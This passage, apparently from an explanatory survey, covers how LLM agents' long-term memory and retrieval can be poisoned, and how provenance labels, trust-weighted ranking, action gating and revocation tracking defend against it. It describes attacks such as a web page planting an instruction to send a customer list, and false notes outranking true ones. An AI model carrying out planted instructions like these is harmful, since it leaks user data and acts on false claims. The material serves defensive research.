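The opposite error is also possible. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that a passage can get a low score because the model learned the same information in training. If the recall had been widely reported, the manufacturer's notice might get a low score even though it supported the agent's decision.

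These methods can trace an output only to passages that the software still keeps separate. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examines coding agents that convert a conversation to plain text, label each line with a source such as "user" or "tool result", and then summarise it. Outside text can contain the same labels, so the model can no longer identify who wrote what. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar loss when an agent rewrites outside text for its memory. In the recall chain, the summariser merged the article and the comment before the factory's agent received either, so even a perfect attribution method could identify the sentence that caused the cancellation but not the stranger who wrote it.

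The tape order instead needs proof that the summary had no effect. *GIF* (2026) measures how small changes to each part of the input would alter the output, and it can certify that no information flowed from a passage. In one example, an address in a user's private notes had no effect on the answer. GIF scored its influence at zero, while a measure based on attention scored it at 9%. A score of zero for the recall summary would be a good reason to let the tape order keep its trusted label. However, the guarantee applies only to inputs close to the one the model received, and the calculation requires access to the model's internals, which the factory would not have if it rented a commercial model.

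## Using trust scores in retrieval, memory and exchanges between agents

The factory's purchasing agent may read the recall summary today and cancel orders because of it a month later. Until then, the summary stays in the agent's memory, a store of notes that the software searches when a new task begins. Saving a note and retrieving it later adds a hop to the aggregation chain, as does sending a message from one agent to another. Some systems use trust scores to choose which notes to show the model.

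### How outside text becomes the agent's own note

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page during research and saves a paraphrase of it as a note. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the list. By then the note looks like the agent's own memory. A filter that checks the wording doesn't flag it, and a log that has lost the link to the web page can't show where it came from.

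Louck calls this laundering and describes two other ways it can happen. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied, or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places so that it seems confirmed.

Models often obscure the source of outside text even when the attacker makes no special effort to hide it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* tested small models that were told to write helpful notes but were not told to track sources. On cases based on AgentDojo, at least 95.8% of the notes presented outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. In the recall case, "a web summary says the recall covers batches 341 to 400" could become "we treat batches 341 to 400 as recalled".

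The note should keep the summary's low integrity label. The software has to store that label separately from the note's text, because an attacker can write "the user confirmed this" in the text.

### Sum, product and veto on the same notes

Memory programs usually rank notes by similarity, a score normally between 0 and 1 that measures how close a note's meaning is to the question. A trust score can change this ranking in three ways. A weighted sum multiplies trust and similarity by set weights and adds the results. A product multiplies similarity by trust. A veto excludes any note below a set trust level and ranks the rest by similarity.

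Suppose the manager asks which valve batches are under recall, and the store holds four notes, two written by the manager and two from the web. The weighted sums below use two pairs of weights from a real memory program, and the product cuts the score of web notes to a quarter.

| Note | Similarity | Sum (0.60 similarity, 0.15 trust) | Sum (0.45 similarity, 0.35 trust) | Product | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
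| Manager's list of recalled batches | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Stranger's false claim, from the web | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.22 | Excluded |
| Honest recall notice, from the web | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.15 | Excluded |
| Manager's note about packing tape | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the smaller trust weight, the stranger's claim comes first. The larger weight corrects that but ranks the packing-tape note above the honest recall notice, because when scores are added, trust raises a note's rank even if the note has nothing to do with the question. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem. But none of the rules ranks the honest notice above the stranger's claim, since both have the same label and the stranger's wording is closer to the question.

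### Why a weighted sum failed in practice

The weights in the table come from Aegis, an open-source memory program that Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested on behalf of its developer. Aegis assigns trust values of 0 to untrusted text, 0.5 to text of unknown origin, 0.7 to internal text such as the user's own messages, 0.85 to privileged text and 1 to system text. If w_s is the similarity weight, w_t is the trust weight and all other terms are equal, an untrusted note outranks an internal one when

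similarity lead > 0.7 × w_t / w_s

With the weights Aegis shipped with, 0.15 and 0.60, the untrusted note needs a lead of only 0.175.

Karunanidhi took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, and had a model write three short exchanges for each question that stated a wrong answer. One said that the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. These exchanges made up 1.2% of the stored text. Because they reused key words from the questions, they scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence, a margin well above the 0.175 they needed.

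| Test | Correct answers | Questions where a false note ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 0% |
| Attack, trust ignored | 30.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 31.7% | 87% |
| Attack, raised trust weight | 47.5% | 2% |

The difference between 30.0% and 31.7% could easily be due to chance. Aegis also screens new notes for suspicious content. This screening caught 83.2% of indirect injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false notes, because a plain false sentence contains nothing suspicious.

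With the raised weights, 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, an untrusted note needs a similarity lead of 0.544 to outrank an internal one. Any internal note with a similarity above 0.46 therefore outranks every untrusted note. To measure the effect on accuracy, Karunanidhi labelled the conversations containing the correct answers as untrusted and ran the test without an attack. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because none of the evidence reached the model, which usually abstained.

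The raised weights looked much better in a test where 18.7% of the stored text was harmless but untrusted, with accuracy under attack rising from 31.7% to 70.0%. However, none of that untrusted text contained answers, so losing it could only help. The factory's situation is closer to the test that ended at 4.2%, since the factory gets most of its recall information from the web.

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would work, because the similarity an attacker can gain is about as large as the normal differences between notes. The argument is reasonable, but the experiments covered only two settings. The raised weights also penalized honest authors most, since they had not written their text to match the question. In the main test, 8.8% of the retrieved text was still false with these weights, while in the other tests the same weights removed all the harmless untrusted text.

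The paper proposes limiting the share of retrieved text that comes from untrusted sources, while reserving some space for them. Nobody has tested this in Aegis. If the agent retrieved 15 notes and at most three could come from untrusted sources, it would still see some recall notices from the web, but a stranger could try to fill all three places.

### When a source marked as poisoned still passes

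Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, used a weighted sum with a cut-off to protect systems that look up documents before answering. Each document gets the score

0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

and the system drops any document that scores below 0.35. Provenance is 1 for an approved source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one marked as poisoned. Consistency measures how many of a document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents.

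A source marked as poisoned gets only 0.045 for provenance, but it can score up to 0.595 in total. With a consistency of 0.6 and a relevance of 0.5, it scores 0.355 and passes. An approved source always passes, even if it is irrelevant and contradicts everything else, because provenance alone gives it 0.45.

A document marked as poisoned starts 0.18 behind one from an unknown source. It could catch up on relevance alone only with a lead of 0.9, which is very unlikely. But a lead of 0.52 in consistency is enough, and false documents written to support the same claim naturally share many words. In tests on three document collections, consistency began to favour the false documents once they made up 21%, 25% and 56% of the retrieved text.

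The full system adds a filter that screens each document beforehand and a vote among three models on the answer. On the main collection, it reduced the success rate of a published attack from 79% to 1%, almost entirely through the filter. When the attacker changed only the formatting, the filter let all 500 false documents through, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. On a second collection, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with the system and 86% without it.

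The defence could make things worse because, when the three models disagreed, it dropped the lowest-scoring documents, which were sometimes the accurate ones. Mohanty and colleagues had also marked the attacker's documents as poisoned in advance. They concede that this was unrealistic, since a system that could already identify poisoned documents would have little need for the defence.

### Multiplying relevance by the trust of a note's ancestors

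*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory for groups of agents that multiplies a note's similarity by its path trust. Path trust depends on the note's ancestors, which are the sources and earlier notes it derives from. It starts at the lowest trust value among the sources. MAP-Graph then multiplies it by 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned, by 0.45 if any is private, and by 0.15 if any source has been revoked, so a note with all three problems keeps less than 2% of that starting value.

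Each penalty applies only once, so ten poisoned ancestors lower the score no more than one does. This is close to the weakest-link rule. Each rewrite also lowers the score slightly, such as by 0.10 for a summary, but the total deduction cannot exceed 0.65, so a long chain of honest rewrites never brings the score to zero.

A note with an untrusted ancestor needs four times the similarity of an otherwise identical trusted note to rank equally. Since similarity can't exceed 1, the untrusted note ranks below every such trusted note with a similarity above 0.25. Multiplying by the trust score can therefore exclude web notes almost as thoroughly as a veto when the store holds many trusted notes on the same subject. Its advantage over a veto is that irrelevant trusted notes don't displace web notes.

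Before this ranking, MAP-Graph removes any notes the agent lacks permission to read. Before an action, it checks the supporting notes again, requiring a path trust of 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. With the default settings, a note with an untrusted ancestor can have a path trust of at most 0.285, so it can't support even an answer by itself.

The researchers tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 artificial office, software and research tasks. None of its 450 poisoned-memory attacks succeeded, compared with 22% for the best alternative, and it allowed 90% of harmless tasks. They then removed its parts one at a time:

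| Version | Poisoned-memory attacks that succeeded | Unsafe actions, all tasks | Harmless tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0% | 1.5% | 90.2% |
| Without path trust | 0% | 8.6% | 88.8% |
| Without the check before actions | 34.9% | 27.0% | 90.0% |

The check before actions did most to stop the attacks, although path trust helped in other cases. Removing the permission filter slightly improved task success, but agents could then read every private note they tried to reach.

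These results show how the rules perform when the labels are correct, because the benchmark supplied the labels. It also simulated every action and cleared the memory after each task, and Wang and colleagues ran it only once, mainly with a small model. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the rules would perform in a store that collects web notes for months.

### Excluding a note or limiting what it can justify

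Vetoing low-trust content before ranking prevents an attacker from making up for low trust with better wording, but it also removes every useful note below the trust threshold. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of a system's evidence came through untrusted channels, the system would become unable to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. An attacker could also exploit the veto by getting an honest source's text into the store through an untrusted channel, so that the agent never sees it.

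A narrower veto lets the agent read the note but not use it as grounds for a consequential action. Louck's system, which works this way, records where each note came from when the agent saves it and keeps the outside label on anything derived from outside text. To pay money or send data based on such a note, the agent needs either two independent trusted sources to confirm the relevant detail or the user to approve that exact action. Louck calls the label "authority", but it functions as an integrity label.

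In tests with eight models, laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored content for trustworthiness and 47% of the time against one that tracked which notes came from which. None succeeded against Louck's system. In a smaller test, a stricter tracking defence stopped laundering through summaries, but attacks that came back through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time.

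The system allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmation. When there was no way to confirm outside information, the completion rate fell from 96% to 77%. Someone still has to approve each legitimate action that rests on unconfirmed outside text. Louck also notes that the system does not stop false notes from affecting ordinary answers, so the factory's agent could still tell the manager that batches 341 to 400 are under recall.

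*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes a similar rule with more levels. A note from an outside source can support reading, but opening pages requires the user's own history, and purchases require the user's recorded confirmation. In the tests, this rule blocked every unauthorised high-risk action as long as the labels were intact.

For the factory, limiting the agent's actions works better than limiting what it reads, because a veto on reading would hide most recall news from it. A veto on cancelling orders would require one approval per recall. The factory would probably need that approval often, because the manufacturer may be the only party that knows which batches are faulty, leaving no second source to consult.

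### Notes and messages from other agents

When agents share a memory, one agent can act on what another has written there. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that records an order as eligible for a refund because a lookup tool returned the wrong result. Another agent can then pay the refund without ever seeing the tool's response. The canary relay test showed that injected commands can spread between agents in the same way.

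Aegis labels notes from other agents as untrusted and prevents any program from giving its notes a higher trust level than the program itself has. MemTX, a memory system built on ideas from databases, treats a new note as tentative until it passes four checks: the evidence behind the note, its dates, any conflict with existing notes, and whether the system is withdrawing anything the note depends on. If a new note contradicts one from a more trusted source, MemTX rejects it. If both sources are equally trusted, it asks the user.

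The evidence check is fairly weak, because an agent can pass it by reporting a confidence of at least 0.6 in its own note. The strictest check before irreversible actions also has a gap, because it only requires the shared memory to contain at least one fully checked note, which need not be the one behind the action. The main tests with language models didn't use this strict version. MemTX still avoided harmful actions with all five models on 90 tasks that its developers wrote, and none of the eight alternatives did.

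An agent could also rely on the sender's reputation. Wu and Konstantinidis designed a network, not specific to AI, in which a newcomer's initial reputation depends on the reputations of the members who vouch for it. Members who leave and return keep their old record. This makes it harder for an attacker to start afresh with a new service.

But even a reliable agent can pass on the stranger's batch numbers in good faith, so the receiving software should give each message the sender's trust label or the data's, whichever is lower.

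### Withdrawing notes after a source turns out to be poisoned

Suppose the factory discovers that a stranger wrote the line about batches 341 to 400. Deleting the saved summary is not enough, because the agent may have copied the numbers into a supplier profile, told the warehouse agent to set those valves aside, and saved a checklist for handling future deliveries. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports an experiment, SkillJack, on agents that turn experience into reusable skills. Of the attacks that worked through such skills, 80.0% still worked after the researchers deleted the poisoned records.

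To find everything that came from the summary, the software must have recorded from the start an identifier for each source, the sources and notes behind every new note, any copies in other agents' stores, and the actions that relied on each note. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds prompt caches, search indexes and saved skills to the places to check. It also points out that if a summary doesn't record its sources, nobody can later trace which notes need correcting. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) considers it an open question how reliably current systems can carry a deletion through to derived profiles.

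Some systems keep at least part of this record:

| System | What it records | After a revocation |
|---|---|---|
| MemTX | Which notes and tool calls each note led to | Withdraws derived beliefs, sets summaries aside for rebuilding and lists the tool calls affected |
| MAP-Graph | Sources, earlier notes, writers, readers and actions | Marks derived notes but keeps them for audit; the record lasts for one task |
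| Graphiti and Zep | Each fact's source and the dates when it was true | Mark the old fact as invalid, but a search may still return it |
| memorywire | The source of each entry | Can delete all entries from one source |

Marking a fact as invalid helps only if searches take the mark into account. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with outdated company policies and their replacements. One outdated policy, for example, allowed software releases with a single reviewer. None of the systems enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy had been revoked, and others recorded it but did not show the mark to the application or did not use it in searches. Two returned both policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. Agents using those two took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

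Checking the old policy's source would have found nothing wrong, because the company wrote it. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that checks each note when the agent retrieves it and withholds any that the store marks as revoked or that conflict with their replacements. The guard fails if the store hides the mark and the old note doesn't clearly contradict its replacement.

Deleting entries by source works reasonably well when the records are good. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, compared seven ways to clean up a poisoned store on its developers' own benchmark. Deleting every entry from untrusted sources did best, with a recovery score of 0.64, while scanning for suspicious content scored only 0.036. Deletion by source failed when the false statement was inside an otherwise genuine note from a trusted source. Deleting the note would also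 remove its true information, so memorywire sets such notes aside for a person to review.

The record of which notes influenced later ones will rarely be exact. A model reads many notes at once, and MAP-Graph lists every note it retrieved as an ancestor of whatever the model then writes, even if the model used only one. Revoking one web page could therefore cast doubt on a large part of the memory. MemTX reduces the loss by setting affected summaries aside until the system can rebuild them from the remaining sources, which works only if the factory has kept the originals. If the record omits a link to an affected note, MemTX never repairs that note. A tool like NeuroTaint, which can trace influence across sessions, might find some of those notes afterwards.

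Some consequences will remain even with a perfect record. The warehouse agent can release the valves it set aside, but the supplier may already have sold the ones from the cancelled orders. MemTX, a system by Li and colleagues, logs such actions as irreversible, so the factory at least has a list of orders to sort out by hand.
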